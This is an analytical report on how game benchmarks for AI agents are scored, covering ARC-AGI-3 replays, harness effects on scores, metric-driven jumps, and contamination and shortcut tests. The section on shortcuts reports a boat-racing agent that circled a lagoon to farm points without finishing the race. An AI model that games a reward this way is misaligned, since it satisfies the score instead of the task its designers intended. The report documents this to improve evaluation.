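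The agents' recorded play was more informative than their scores. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays and reasoning traces from two models that scored 0.43% and 0.18%. Coding agents compared each run with a written solution, and researchers then checked the findings by hand.

Both models often noticed what an action did without working out what it was for. In a game called cd82, for example, Opus 4.7 had learned by its sixth step how to turn a container and how to pour or dip paint, but it never combined these actions to copy the target pattern. Both models also mistook new games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about matching keys, as if it were *Breakout*.

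Otherwise they failed in nearly opposite ways. Opus tended to settle on a wrong theory early and act on it confidently. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities and was more likely to mention the right one, but didn't commit to it. In ar25, where the pieces move as mirror images, GPT-5.5 mentioned the mirror effect but then moved on to comparing the game with *Tetris*, *Frogger* and *Pong*. The models' developers would therefore have different problems to fix, which they couldn't have learned from the scores of 0.43% and 0.18% alone.

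The replays also show that a small positive score can overstate how well a model understood a game. Opus scored 2.04% on ka59, all of it from the first level, which it finished in 37 actions on the mistaken premise that a click teleported its character. The level could be finished without correcting that error. On the second level, where the player has to match shapes and push them, Opus kept clicking on targets and got no further.

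Some of this behaviour may be due to the test setup rather than the models. GPT-5.5 returned no reasoning in the official test, so its traces came from a special mode that asks for fuller explanations. OpenAI also found that agents lose their private reasoning after every move in this harness, which might well make them keep reopening questions they had already settled. ARC Prize's account of what GPT-5.5 did is convincing, but its explanation, that the model had difficulty compressing its observations into a theory, is less certain.

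### Can the choice of metric create a jump?

Researchers have reported that large language models gained some abilities suddenly, with small models scoring near zero on a task and models past a certain size doing well. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the tasks. Their argument is relevant to interpreting a rise in scores like the one on ARC-AGI-3.

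Suppose a correct answer consists of ten tokens, the small pieces of text that a model produces one at a time, and the test gives credit only if all ten are right. If a model's chance of getting each token right rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, its chance of a fully correct answer rises from 0.1% to 3% to 35%. The score appears to leap even though the ability improves smoothly. The same arithmetic applies to the game with 20 checkpoints.

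Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on models from the GPT-3 family doing multiplication and addition. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the sudden jumps became gradual improvements. With larger test sets, they also found that small models which had seemed to have no ability scored above chance. In a survey of BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the reported jumps occurred under two metrics, neither of which gives partial credit.

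Jason Wei, lead author of the 2022 paper that had popularised the idea of sudden abilities, replied that the strict metric is often the one people care about. An arithmetic answer with most of its digits right is still wrong, so a model that starts getting whole sums right really does become much more useful to someone who needs correct answers. Schaeffer and colleagues' claim concerned what was happening inside the models and whether anyone could predict it, and they had not denied Wei's point.

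Later work left the question partly open. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, sampled answers from small models repeatedly until one was correct, which let them measure success rates too low for an ordinary test to detect. They found steady improvement even where ordinary scores stayed near zero, though on some tasks it sped up as models grew. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that on some tasks models stayed at chance until their general skill at predicting text passed a threshold, even when the metric gave partial credit. The choice of metric can therefore produce an apparent jump in ability, but it doesn't explain every jump.

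ARC-AGI-3's metric, RHAE, can give a score near zero to an agent that has completed part of a game. It gives later levels more weight and squares the ratio of human to agent actions, so an agent that finishes two of six levels, taking twice as many actions as a human on each, scores 3.6%.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Assume that every game has six levels, that an agent passes each level with the same probability, and that it plays as efficiently as people when it passes. The leading scores then correspond to these chances of passing a level:

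| Score on the standard harness | Implied chance of passing each level |
|---|---|
| 0.50% (March) | 9% |
| 7.8% (9 July) | 47% |
| 30.2% (24 July) | 74% |
| 62.7% (September) | 89% |
| 79% (November) | 95% |

On these assumptions, the chance of passing a level improved most between March and early July, even though the score rose by only seven points and the models still looked very weak. It improved less when the score rose from 30% to 63%.

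The assumptions may be wrong, because ARC Prize sees a "binary-like pattern" in how frontier models play. If understanding a game is all or nothing, a score of 30% could mean that an agent mastered about three games in ten and made no progress in the rest. Improvement would then come in real jumps, one game at a time, and the average score would rise in proportion to the number of games mastered.

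The average score fits both accounts, but the results for individual games would differ. If an agent had a 74% chance of passing each level, about 58% of its games would end with at least one level finished and at least one unfinished, compared with almost none if understanding were all or nothing. ARC Prize publishes replays of its test runs, so readers can count these partly finished games for any given model.

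## How much of the score belongs to the model and how much to its harness

GPT-5.6 Sol has scored 13.3%, 38.3% and 99.0% on the same 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness. All three results are from 2026 and used the model's maximum reasoning setting.

### What a harness can change

The people who build a harness decide on most of the conditions under which a model plays:

- Memory: which earlier screens, moves and thoughts the model can still see
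- Observations: whether it gets a picture, a grid of numbers, or labels read from the game's internal data
- Tools: whether it can zoom in, run code, or ask a program for the shortest path
- Time: whether the game waits for its reply, and how many actions, hours or dollars a run may use
- Hints: what the prompt explains about the goal, the controls and good play
- Human intervention: whether anybody changes the harness or gives advice during the run

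A single change to the harness can determine whether a model finishes a game. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) describes harnesses that an agent can modify as it plays. In one version, an agent built on GPT-5.6 Terra could only add to its written memory. It finished one of the six levels of the ARC-AGI-3 game tr87, in 1,415 actions, because it had misread the picture and repeated the mistake in its notes. In another version, it could also write tools, and within a few turns it wrote programs to read the pixels. It then finished the same level in 32 actions and the whole game in 256. On a different game, lp85, Claude Opus 4.8 finished all eight levels with or without the ability to write tools, though writing them cut its actions from 271 to 104.

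A tester can measure what one part of a harness contributes by running the same model on the same games with and without it. The reasoning setting and run limits have to stay the same, and both versions need enough runs to show how much scores vary by luck. *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* (2025) made this kind of comparison with ten models. Help with reading the screen was most useful in spatial games such as *Sokoban* and *Tetris*, while memory mattered more in *2048* and *Candy Crush*, where the benefit of a move can come much later.

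### OpenAI's experiment with memory

In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly on ARC-AGI-3 when it had already finished *Pokémon FireRed*. OpenAI staff read some of the attempts and traced much of the poor performance to two features of the official harness.

GPT-5.6 Sol thinks in private messages before it replies, and OpenAI trains it with those messages left in the conversation. The official harness deleted them after every action. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. When OpenAI switched on retained reasoning, a setting that keeps the private messages, the model thought for less time before each action and followed more coherent strategies.

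The other feature was how the harness handled long games. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the official harness deleted the oldest messages. Each screen is a grid of 64 × 64 cells, so about 40 screens reach that limit, and an agent on a late level could no longer see how it had solved the early ones. OpenAI instead used compaction, which replaces the old conversation with a summary.

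With both settings on, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

On the same games, the settings multiplied the score by 2.9, to 38.3%. Comparing 38.3% with the official 7.8% makes the increase look almost fivefold, but the official score comes from a different set of games, the semi-private ones.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* made a similar comparison, setting Sol's 38.3% against 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. But Sol's score is from the public games, while Opus 5's is from the semi-private ones. On the public games, Opus 5 scored 40.7% with the official harness, according to a calculation in *VISTA* from ARC Prize's published results for each game. That is slightly higher than Sol's score, even though Opus 5 ran without the new settings.

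### Which of the two settings helped?

OpenAI reported only the combined effect. Lencevicius (2026), in *When the harness decides success*, tried to separate the parts, using a different model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, on four public games. ARC Prize's Standard harness deletes old turns and invites the model to write notes to itself. Its Provider Adapter summarises old turns and returns the model's earlier reasoning, but has no such invitation. Lencevicius built two versions in between:

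| Harness | Old turns | Invitation to take notes | Earlier reasoning returned | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Deleted | Yes | No | 9.2% |
| First in-between version | Summarised | Yes | No | 63.1% |
| Second in-between version | Summarised | No | No | 36.3% |
| Provider Adapter | Summarised | No | Yes | 71.8% |

Summarising old turns instead of deleting them closed 86% of the score gap between the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter, without returning any private reasoning. Removing the invitation to take notes lowered the score by 43% of the gap, and returning the reasoning raised it by 57% of the gap.

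These shares are very uncertain. Each average uses one counted run per game, and two runs of the Standard harness on the same game scored 58% and 18%. For another result in the table, Lencevicius replaced a failed run after raising the limit on summary length. If the original run counted, the share for returned reasoning would fall from 57% to 35%. Lencevicius also chose games on which the Provider Adapter was already known to do much better. The experiment is good evidence that memory matters in these games, but it doesn't settle which kind matters most.

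A simpler test by Lencevicius helps explain why deletion can be so harmful. In each of 200 short episodes, a low-cost OpenAI model was given a fact early on and later had to pick it from ten options. It always answered correctly when it had the full history, and also when the harness deleted old turns but let it look the fact up again. When the turns were deleted and it couldn't look the fact up, it answered correctly in 15 of 200 episodes (7.5%), about what guessing would give. A small Anthropic model showed the same contrast.

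This may be why harnesses seem to matter less in programming, where an agent can usually reread the files it has forgotten. In a puzzle game, an agent that forgets a rule must use more actions to rediscover it unless it wrote the rule down. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compared three coding harnesses across seven models and found that none led consistently. On its larger set of tasks, eight of twelve differences between pairs of harnesses were within five percentage points. In one case, the second run alone would have looked like a harness effect.

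### Why a part has no fixed value

The VISTA harness, built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took GPT-5.6 Sol from 13.3% to 99.0% on the public games. *VISTA* reports the score after each addition:

| Harness | Score | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Official harness, with screens as text grids | 13.3% | |
| Pictures in place of text grids | 47.3% | +34.0 |
| Looser limits on actions and time | 51.7% | +4.3 |
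| Continuous conversation with compaction | 65.8% | +14.2 |
| Two files for notes, with instructions | 70.1% | +4.2 |
| Access to every past picture, with zoom | 94.1% | +24.1 |
| Exact colour values for chosen pixels | 99.0% | +4.9 |

Switching from text grids to pictures raised the score by 34 points in a harness with a poor memory. But when the researchers put text grids back into the finished harness, which had a good memory, the score stayed about the same. Pictures may have helped partly by leaving room for more of the game's history, since a picture takes about 308 tokens and a grid about 4,000.

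The contribution of the model varies in the same way. These are scores on the public games:

| Model | Official harness | VISTA | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.3% | 99.0% | 85.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 40.7% | 100.0% | 59.3 |
| Lead of Opus 5 in points | 27.4 | 1.0 | |

Opus 5 leads by 27 points in one harness and by one point in the other, so no fixed percentage of a score is due to the model. Opus 5 also ran at a higher reasoning setting in VISTA, so its gain there is not purely due to the harness. VISTA can't make up for every difference between models, though. It scored 66.9% with GLM-5.3 Flash, an open-weight model.

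### GPT-6 Astra under two official harnesses

The largest published comparison of ARC Prize's two harnesses uses GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize ran it on the semi-private games in September 2026 at six reasoning settings:

| Reasoning setting | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Gain in points | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,098 | $17,332 |
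| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The headline figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best result from each harness and come from different reasoning settings. With both harnesses at the same setting, the Provider Adapter added 35.9 points at max and 80.5 at low, so here too the effect of a harness depends on what it is combined with.

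The better memory also saved money, because the model didn't have to work out the same things repeatedly. The Provider Adapter run cost a third less than the Standard one at the max setting, and less than half as much at the high setting. On games that both harnesses solved, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens.

With the Provider Adapter, however, the scores are all close to 100%, so they no longer separate the reasoning settings. The Standard harness was better for telling strong agents apart in this case.

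### NVIDIA's 100% and its 30% baseline

NVIDIA (2026) announced in August that its agent system AVO had raised Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 "from a 30% model baseline to 100%". NVIDIA built AVO for programming and first used it to speed up software for graphics chips. AVO keeps a memory during long tasks, and a supervisor steps in when the main agent is stuck or repeating itself. For ARC-AGI-3, it gave the model text grids and no pictures. The agent finished all 183 levels of the 25 public games in 6,624 actions.

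The two scores come from different sets of games. The baseline of 30.16%, reported in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), is an official score, so it was measured on the semi-private games. On the public games, the baseline is 40.7%, which makes the gap 59 points instead of 70.

Even 59 points is not the effect of AVO alone, because the two scores came from different test conditions. ARC Prize ran Opus 5 at the high reasoning setting and stopped it on each level after five times the human number of actions, while NVIDIA used a different reasoning setting and evaluation setup. NVIDIA's headline claim is stronger than its announcement supports, since the text lower down acknowledges that the two numbers don't directly measure AVO's contribution.

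NVIDIA also calculates that AVO took about 12% fewer actions than VISTA with the same model, based on 7,542 actions for VISTA. The October version of *VISTA* gives 7,302, which reduces the difference to 9%.

A perfect score on the public games is, by itself, weak evidence about the model inside the agent. To show this, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on all of them by replaying human moves, as *ARC-AGI-3* explains. AVO's agent had to discover the rules through play rather than replay human moves. But NVIDIA based parts of its game interface on VISTA, whose designers had worked with these same games. A result on the private games would be much stronger evidence that the system can handle games its builders haven't seen.

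### Pokémon with and without help

On VideoGameBench in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached no checkpoint in *Pokémon Crystal*, although the same model had finished the very similar *Pokémon Blue* on the public stream Gemini Plays Pokémon. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the streamed agent's tools and extra information, which their benchmark bans.

*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the model, describes the streamed agent's harness:

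- Data from the game's memory, partly laid over the picture of the screen
- General tips on how to play
- A second copy of Gemini that reviewed the play every 25 turns and pointed out mistakes
- A pathfinder and a solver for boulder puzzles, both of which were further copies of Gemini with specialised prompts

Claude Plays Pokémon, a stream of Claude 3.7 Sonnet playing *Pokémon Red*, gave its model less help than Gemini had. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, a forum post from spring 2025, points out that Gemini had more detailed screen labels than Claude and a text map of the areas it had explored. At that time Gemini had taken about 68,000 actions and Claude about 215,000. The comparison was between two harnesses as well as two models, although many people saw it as a contest between the models.

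The Gemini harness changed during the run, and accounts differ on how much direct help the model got. In *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), the harness's developer denies giving specific hints, except for telling the model to talk to a certain character twice to get a key. But the forum post reports that the developer also told Gemini to stay on a particular floor of a maze, and Zhang and colleagues mention the same instruction. That instruction doesn't seem to have helped, since Gemini left the floor anyway. The developer also says the Claude stream went through similar refinements behind the scenes.

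Tools may not explain the whole gap between the streamed Gemini run and the VideoGameBench results. Zhang and colleagues stopped a run after about 2,000 steps without a new checkpoint, while the streamed Gemini took tens of thousands of actions. The games were also different. A fair test of the tools would give both agents the same game and the same number of steps.

Two smaller comparisons are more informative. *Research Notes* describes running Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 on *Pokémon Red* with the same basic harness, and concludes that performance depends heavily on the tools provided. Google kept the Gemini harness and swapped the model, and *Gemini 2.5* reports that this strongly affected performance. Finishing the game required both the model and the harness.

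#### Playing from the screen alone

By 2026, models could finish Pokémon games without map data. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beat *Pokémon FireRed* on a public stream with a "vision-only" harness. Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had finished a Pokémon game from screenshots, with no maps, navigation aids or extra game data, and said that earlier Claude models had needed a complex harness.

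| Agent | What the model saw | Known help | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoGameBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Raw screen | Recent frames, scratchpad | No checkpoint in *Crystal* |
| Gemini Plays Pokémon, Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Screen, game data, text map | Pathfinder, puzzle solver, reviewer, changes during the run | Finished *Blue* |
| Claude Plays Pokémon, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | Screen with simpler labels | Refinements to the harness | Still playing *Red* after about 215,000 actions |
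| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | Screen only | Not specified | Finished *FireRed* |
| Claude Fable 5 (2026) | Screen only | Described only as minimal | Finished a Pokémon game |

These results are strong evidence that models improved, because they could now read the screen and find their way without the aids their predecessors had relied on. But a "vision-only" agent, which sees nothing except the screen, can still have a good memory system, thousands of extra steps or several attempts. The blogger qingze, who set out to replicate Anthropic's run, complains in *i replicated the vision only pokemon run anthropic showcased* that the company published no harness code and no figures for steps, tokens, cost or attempts. Without these, nobody can tell how close the conditions were to VideoGameBench's.

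Another approach lets the model build its own aids. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes a system that started *Pokémon Red* and *Pokémon Emerald* with no handmade tools or stored knowledge. The model could save memories, write reusable skills and revise its own prompt, and it reached early-to-middle milestones in both games. A pathfinder that the model wrote itself is better evidence of the model's ability than one written by a programmer, although the harness still has to provide somewhere to write and run it.

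### What pausing the game changed

VideoGameBench Lite, the version that pauses while the model responds, tests one part of the harness, the time a model has to think. Here are the average scores on the three Lite games, calculated for the real-time version from the published results on the same games:

| Model | Real time | Paused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 1.6% |
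| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 1.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0% | 0% |

Both higher scores come from reaching the first checkpoint of *Kirby's Dream Land*. Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached it in real time, so its score rose from the published 0.48% to 1.6% only because it was averaged over three games instead of ten. No model reached a checkpoint in *Doom II* or *Link's Awakening*, with or without the pause.

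Zhang and colleagues write that every model did considerably better on Lite, in both score and play. The scores support this for only two of the five models. Each of those gains is one checkpoint from a single run, and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed that checkpoint in one of its five real-time runs. Slow replies clearly hurt the models in a real-time platform game, but most of the zeros had other causes.

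### A common harness or the developer's own?

ARC Prize originally wanted one minimal harness for every model. It argues in *ARC-AGI-3* that a score from a more elaborate harness partly reflects the skill of its designers, and that a truly general system shouldn't need such help. One hand-built harness took Opus 4.6 to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0.0% on another. This supports the concern about designers, because ARC Prize had asked for harnesses built around just three public games.

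A shared harness also exposes weaknesses that a better one would compensate for. The Standard prompt tells the model that its reply carries over, so a model that loses track of the rules has failed to write down what it needed. The Standard score is therefore the relevant one for judging whether a model can manage its own memory.

OpenAI replies that its models learn to work with their reasoning retained, and that ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex both run that way. A score obtained without this setting applies to a product that hardly anybody uses. OpenAI has a commercial interest here, since it recommends its own newer interface to customers, but its argument is sound regardless. A generic harness isn't neutral if some models depend more than others on what it deletes. The comparison with people is also uneven, because the human testers could remember their reasoning between moves.

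François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, compromised on this. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that a developer offers to all its customers. He conceded that using different settings for different developers creates "a potential parity issue", but found this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of result.

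Publishing both is the right solution, because the choice of harness can change which model comes first. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led GPT-6.2 Astra on the Standard harness, but GPT-6.2 Astra is ahead in ARC Prize's results table, which doesn't name the harness. *When Agents Fail* (2026) also found that changing the harness can reverse the ranking of models on benchmarks of other kinds of agent work.

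Neither harness's score reflects the model alone, and the boundary between model and harness keeps changing. ARC Prize expects the best general ideas from harnesses to end up inside the developers' own systems. Step-by-step reasoning, for example, began as a prompting technique and was later built into OpenAI's o1. If a developer builds better memory into its model's standard interface, the model's score could rise even on an unchanged minimal harness.

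### Facts that belong beside a score

A reader can't interpret a game score without knowing how the agent played. This table lists the facts to ask for and gives them for two of the results above.

| Fact | OpenAI's 38.3% | NVIDIA's 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 29 July 2026 | 21 August 2026 |
| Model and reasoning setting | GPT-5.6 Sol, max | Claude Opus 5, setting not named |
| Games | 25 public games | 25 public games |
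| Metric | RHAE | RHAE |
| Observations | Text grids | Text grids |
| Memory | Retained reasoning, compaction | AVO's persistent memory |
| Tools and other help | None mentioned | AVO's own agent system, with a supervisor |
| Limits on actions, time and money | Not given | Not given |
| Number of runs, and which one counted | Not given | Not given |
| Human help during the run | None mentioned | None mentioned |
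| Cost | About a sixth of the official run's output tokens, no price | Not given |

Readers can compare two models using scores that match in every row except the model, the date and the cost. They can judge a harness using scores that share the same model, reasoning setting, games and run limits.

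## Memorised games and shortcuts to a high score

ARC Prize's replay program gets a perfect score on the public games of ARC-AGI-3 without understanding any of them. Agents can also score well without the ability that the tester wants to measure, for several reasons:

- The model remembers a walkthrough, map or script from its training data. Researchers call this contamination.
- The developer trained the model on games that closely resemble the ones in the test.
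- The agent repeats a fixed sequence of actions that happens to work.
- The agent earns points without pursuing the goal of the game.

### The Brute and sticky actions

Atari games are the clearest demonstration of a fixed sequence. The original console had no source of randomness, and the software researchers used to run its games always started a given game in the same state, so the same button presses always led to the same result.

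*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) describes the Brute, a program designed to exploit games that respond identically whenever the same actions are repeated. The Brute records the sequences of actions it has tried and the points they earned. It then replays the best sequence, occasionally taking a random action to look for a better one. It learns nothing about how enemies or walls behave. In an early evaluation, it still beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 Atari games.

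The paper's remedy, called sticky actions, is a 25% chance at every step that the game ignores the new action and repeats the previous one. A player who watches the screen can correct for this, but a memorised sequence soon goes wrong. The chance that a sequence with 20 button changes makes all of them on time is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%.

The researchers tested the Brute and DQN, DeepMind's learning agent from 2015, with and without sticky actions. These are average scores after 50 million frames of play:

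| Game | Brute, normal | Brute, sticky | DQN, normal | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Asterix* | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| *Beam Rider* | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| *Freeway* | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| *Seaquest* | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| *Space Invaders* | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute scored about twice as much as DQN in *Asterix* and *Space Invaders* without sticky actions, but DQN scored far higher in both games when sticky actions were used.

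Unreliable controls make most games a little harder, so a lower score with sticky actions does not by itself prove memorisation. *Dopamine* (2018), which presents software for such experiments, reports that sticky actions usually lowered the scores of both DQN and a stronger agent, Rainbow, but Rainbow stayed ahead. The size of the drop is more informative. In *Asterix*, the Brute lost 96% of its score and DQN lost 11%.

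Some researchers instead made the agent wait for a random length of time at the start of each game. This is a weaker check because everything after the start remains predictable.

### New levels of the same game

Sticky actions disrupt a memorised sequence of actions but leave the map unchanged, so an agent can still memorise a single level. Procgen, introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), avoids this problem because its generated levels can differ in layout, appearance and starting positions.

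*Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) describes the standard test. Researchers train an agent on 200 levels of a game in easy mode, or 500 in hard mode, then test it on levels drawn from everything the game's level generator can produce. The difference between its training and test scores shows how much of the agent's skill was specific to its training levels. Leading learning methods of the time, such as PPO, had a significant gap in all 16 games. Testing agents only on their training levels would not have revealed this gap.

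New levels expose a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on them. In one Procgen game, the player has to reach a coin, which is normally at the far end of the level. Researchers trained an agent on such levels and then put the coin in random places. The agent ran competently to the end of the level and ignored the coin, except when it bumped into the coin by chance. It would have scored highly on any number of new levels with the coin at the end.

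### Points without finishing the race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent the company trained on *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the goal is to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI had assumed the score would reflect racing, and had included the game in an internal benchmark of racing games. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, and it got a high score without finishing the course.

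An invented example shows why this works. Suppose a course has 40 targets worth 10 points each, so a boat that hits them all and finishes earns 400 points. A boat that instead keeps circling through three targets that reappear earns 30 points per lap. Its score passes 400 on the 14th lap and keeps rising for as long as the game runs.

DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward, meaning points for intermediate steps that make a task easier to learn. Such points can change which strategy is best unless they have a particular form, called potential-based. In its simplest version, every position has a value Φ and the agent earns the change in value:

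reward = Φ(new position) − Φ(old position)

In that case, a boat that returns to its starting point earns nothing, however many targets it passed. Scores based on the furthest checkpoint reached, such as VideoGameBench's, give similar protection because reaching a checkpoint twice earns no more than reaching it once.

The boat's behaviour is a different problem from the Brute's, because an agent that steers well can circle a lagoon even with unreliable controls. Testers would spot it immediately from a success rate or a recording of the race. They can also ban shortcuts they already know about, as Epoch AI did with one card in its test on the card game *Earthborne Rangers*.

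### What language models remember

Contamination is a bigger problem with language models, because their training data covers much of the web. One response is to keep some games secret, as VideoGameBench does with three of its ten. Zhang and colleagues judged these to be about as difficult as the public games. If they were harder, models would score lower on them even without having memorised the public ones. But the models of 2025 scored too low on both sets for the comparison to show whether memorisation had helped.

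*LMGAME-BENCH* (2025), which presents a suite of six well-known games, describes more direct tests for two of them. In the first, the researchers shuffled the opening ten pictures from a level of *Super Mario Bros.* and asked six models to restore the order. The best model, o3, was 31% accurate, compared with 9% for random ordering.

Models that ordered the pictures better also tended to rank higher in the game, with a correlation of 0.71. The paper treats visual contamination as negligible because this correlation was not statistically significant. But with six models, a correlation has to exceed 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the test could easily miss a real effect. A model may also order the pictures correctly by following Mario's movement, without remembering the level.

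The second test used *Ace Attorney*, a courtroom game whose full script is available online. The researchers asked models to write out the evidence and cross-examinations from the first two cases, and a program measured how close their answers were in meaning to the real text. Across 11 models, the correlation between this similarity and the game score was 0.77. OpenAI's o3 came closest to the script and scored 23, while Llama 4 Maverick was among the furthest from it and scored 0.

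Memory doesn't fully explain the scores. o1 had the highest score, 26, but ranked only fourth for similarity, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked third and scored 6. Stronger models also tend to remember more text and reason better, which would produce a correlation between similarity and score even if memory didn't help them play.

The researchers then tried to make memory less useful. They replaced names with labels such as "Lawyer 1" and "Evidence A", paraphrased the background and the key contradictions, and told the models to forget what they knew of the game and explain each action. Among the six models tested on both versions, the correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.62, though the paper says that it "disappears". With so few models, the true value after the changes could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.95, so the result doesn't show whether the changes worked. The size of each model's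 drop in score would be better evidence than the correlation.

According to the paper, contamination is negligible in the suite's *Tetris*, *2048*, *Candy Crush* and *Sokoban* because these games have so many possible positions. A model is therefore unlikely to remember the exact board, but it could still remember good strategy.

### Famous games and little-known ones

For SpeedrunBench, Fujinuma and colleagues paired each of three famous games with an open-source game of the same genre. The pairs are *Super Mario* and *SuperTux*, *Pokémon* and *Tuxemon*, and *Mario Kart 64* and *SuperTuxKart*. Routes and records for the open-source games are much less likely to be in training data, so agents that rely on remembered routes should do worse on them.

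The test of contamination uses *Pokémon* and *Tuxemon*. Each agent receives a complete list of button presses that reaches the first gym and has 200 turns to make it faster. On each turn it edits the list, and the software replays the result. An earlier preprint by Fujinuma and colleagues and the version from October 2026 report very different results:

| | Earlier preprint | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
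| Best improvement in *Pokémon* | 24.4% | At most 1% |
| Best improvement in *Tuxemon* | 5.9% | 6.9% |
| Agents that never reached the *Tuxemon* gym | 4 of 11 | 4 of 10 |

In the preprint, the best agent improved far more on the famous game, while in the October version the best agents improved more on the little-known one. Both versions nevertheless present their results as signs that popular games are in the training data. They almost certainly are, but the test is weak evidence that memory affected the scores, because the two versions draw the same conclusion from opposite results.

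The starting runs are another possible explanation. The *Pokémon* run came from Claude Opus 5 and included two lost battles, and Kimi K3 made most of its 24.4% improvement by avoiding one of them. The *Tuxemon* run followed a scripted route. The two runs therefore left different amounts of time to save, regardless of what the models had memorised.

The October version also reports a correlation of −0.18 between the models' rankings on the two games and concludes that results on a popular game don't predict results on an unfamiliar one. With ten models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.5. The *Pokémon* ranking is also fragile, because it depends on improvements of 1% or less.

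Results on the platform games suggest that agents can do well even when a game is not famous. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came within 7% of the human record on a level of *SuperTux*, and GLM 5.2 came within 3% on a level of *Super Mario Land*, when each could test up to 200 versions per turn. But *SuperTux* is open source, so a model may have read its code even if it has seen few walkthroughs.

Remembering a game can also make a model play worse. Fujinuma and colleagues mention that Gemini 2.5 Pro confused two versions of *Pokémon* and looked for tea where the game it was playing required soda. Mistakes like this are good evidence that a model is relying on memory, since nothing on the screen could have suggested the tea.

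### Generated games

A benchmark can also generate new games. *GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) adapted a collection of 118 simple arcade games, each written in a short description language that defines its rules and levels. People or programs can write new games in this language when the old ones become too familiar. In the tests, the model received the rules and a map of the game in text symbols, but no record of its earlier moves.

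GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, won 10.27% of its attempts across all 118 games. Li and colleagues also tested nine models on six of the games, two of which share the rules of *Sokoban*, where the player pushes boxes onto targets. One has generated levels. The other has levels that people designed for XSokoban, a public collection. The table gives win rates for the four best models and two search programs, which plan by simulating moves:

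| Player | Generated levels | Human-designed levels |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-r3.2 | 56% | 24% |
| o3-mini | 52% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 4% |
| sampleMCTS (search program) | 40% | 0% |
| olets (search program) | 24% | 0% |

The models did much worse on the public levels, where they should have done better if they had relied on remembered solutions. The search programs, which have no training text to remember, also won less often there, so the human-designed levels must be harder.

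The results therefore give no sign that memory helped most of the models, though the difference in difficulty could hide a small benefit. The exception is DeepSeek, which won 24% of its attempts on levels that the search programs never solved. This could reflect better reasoning or some memory of the puzzles.

A stronger test would compare existing games with newly generated ones of the same difficulty. The new games would need new rules as well as new levels, because many of the 118 existing games imitate well-known arcade games.

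### Why private tests may not be enough

A private test set prevents a model from memorising the exact questions. ARC Prize argues in *ARC-AGI-3* that a private set no longer protects a benchmark whose public and private tasks are very similar.

The evidence comes from the two earlier ARC tests, which use puzzles made of coloured squares. A model receives each puzzle as a grid of numbers, each standing for a colour. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours, but the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which are the correct colours for those numbers. Even if a model guessed which ten colours the numbers stood for, it would have only a 1 in 90 chance of matching these two numbers to the right colours.

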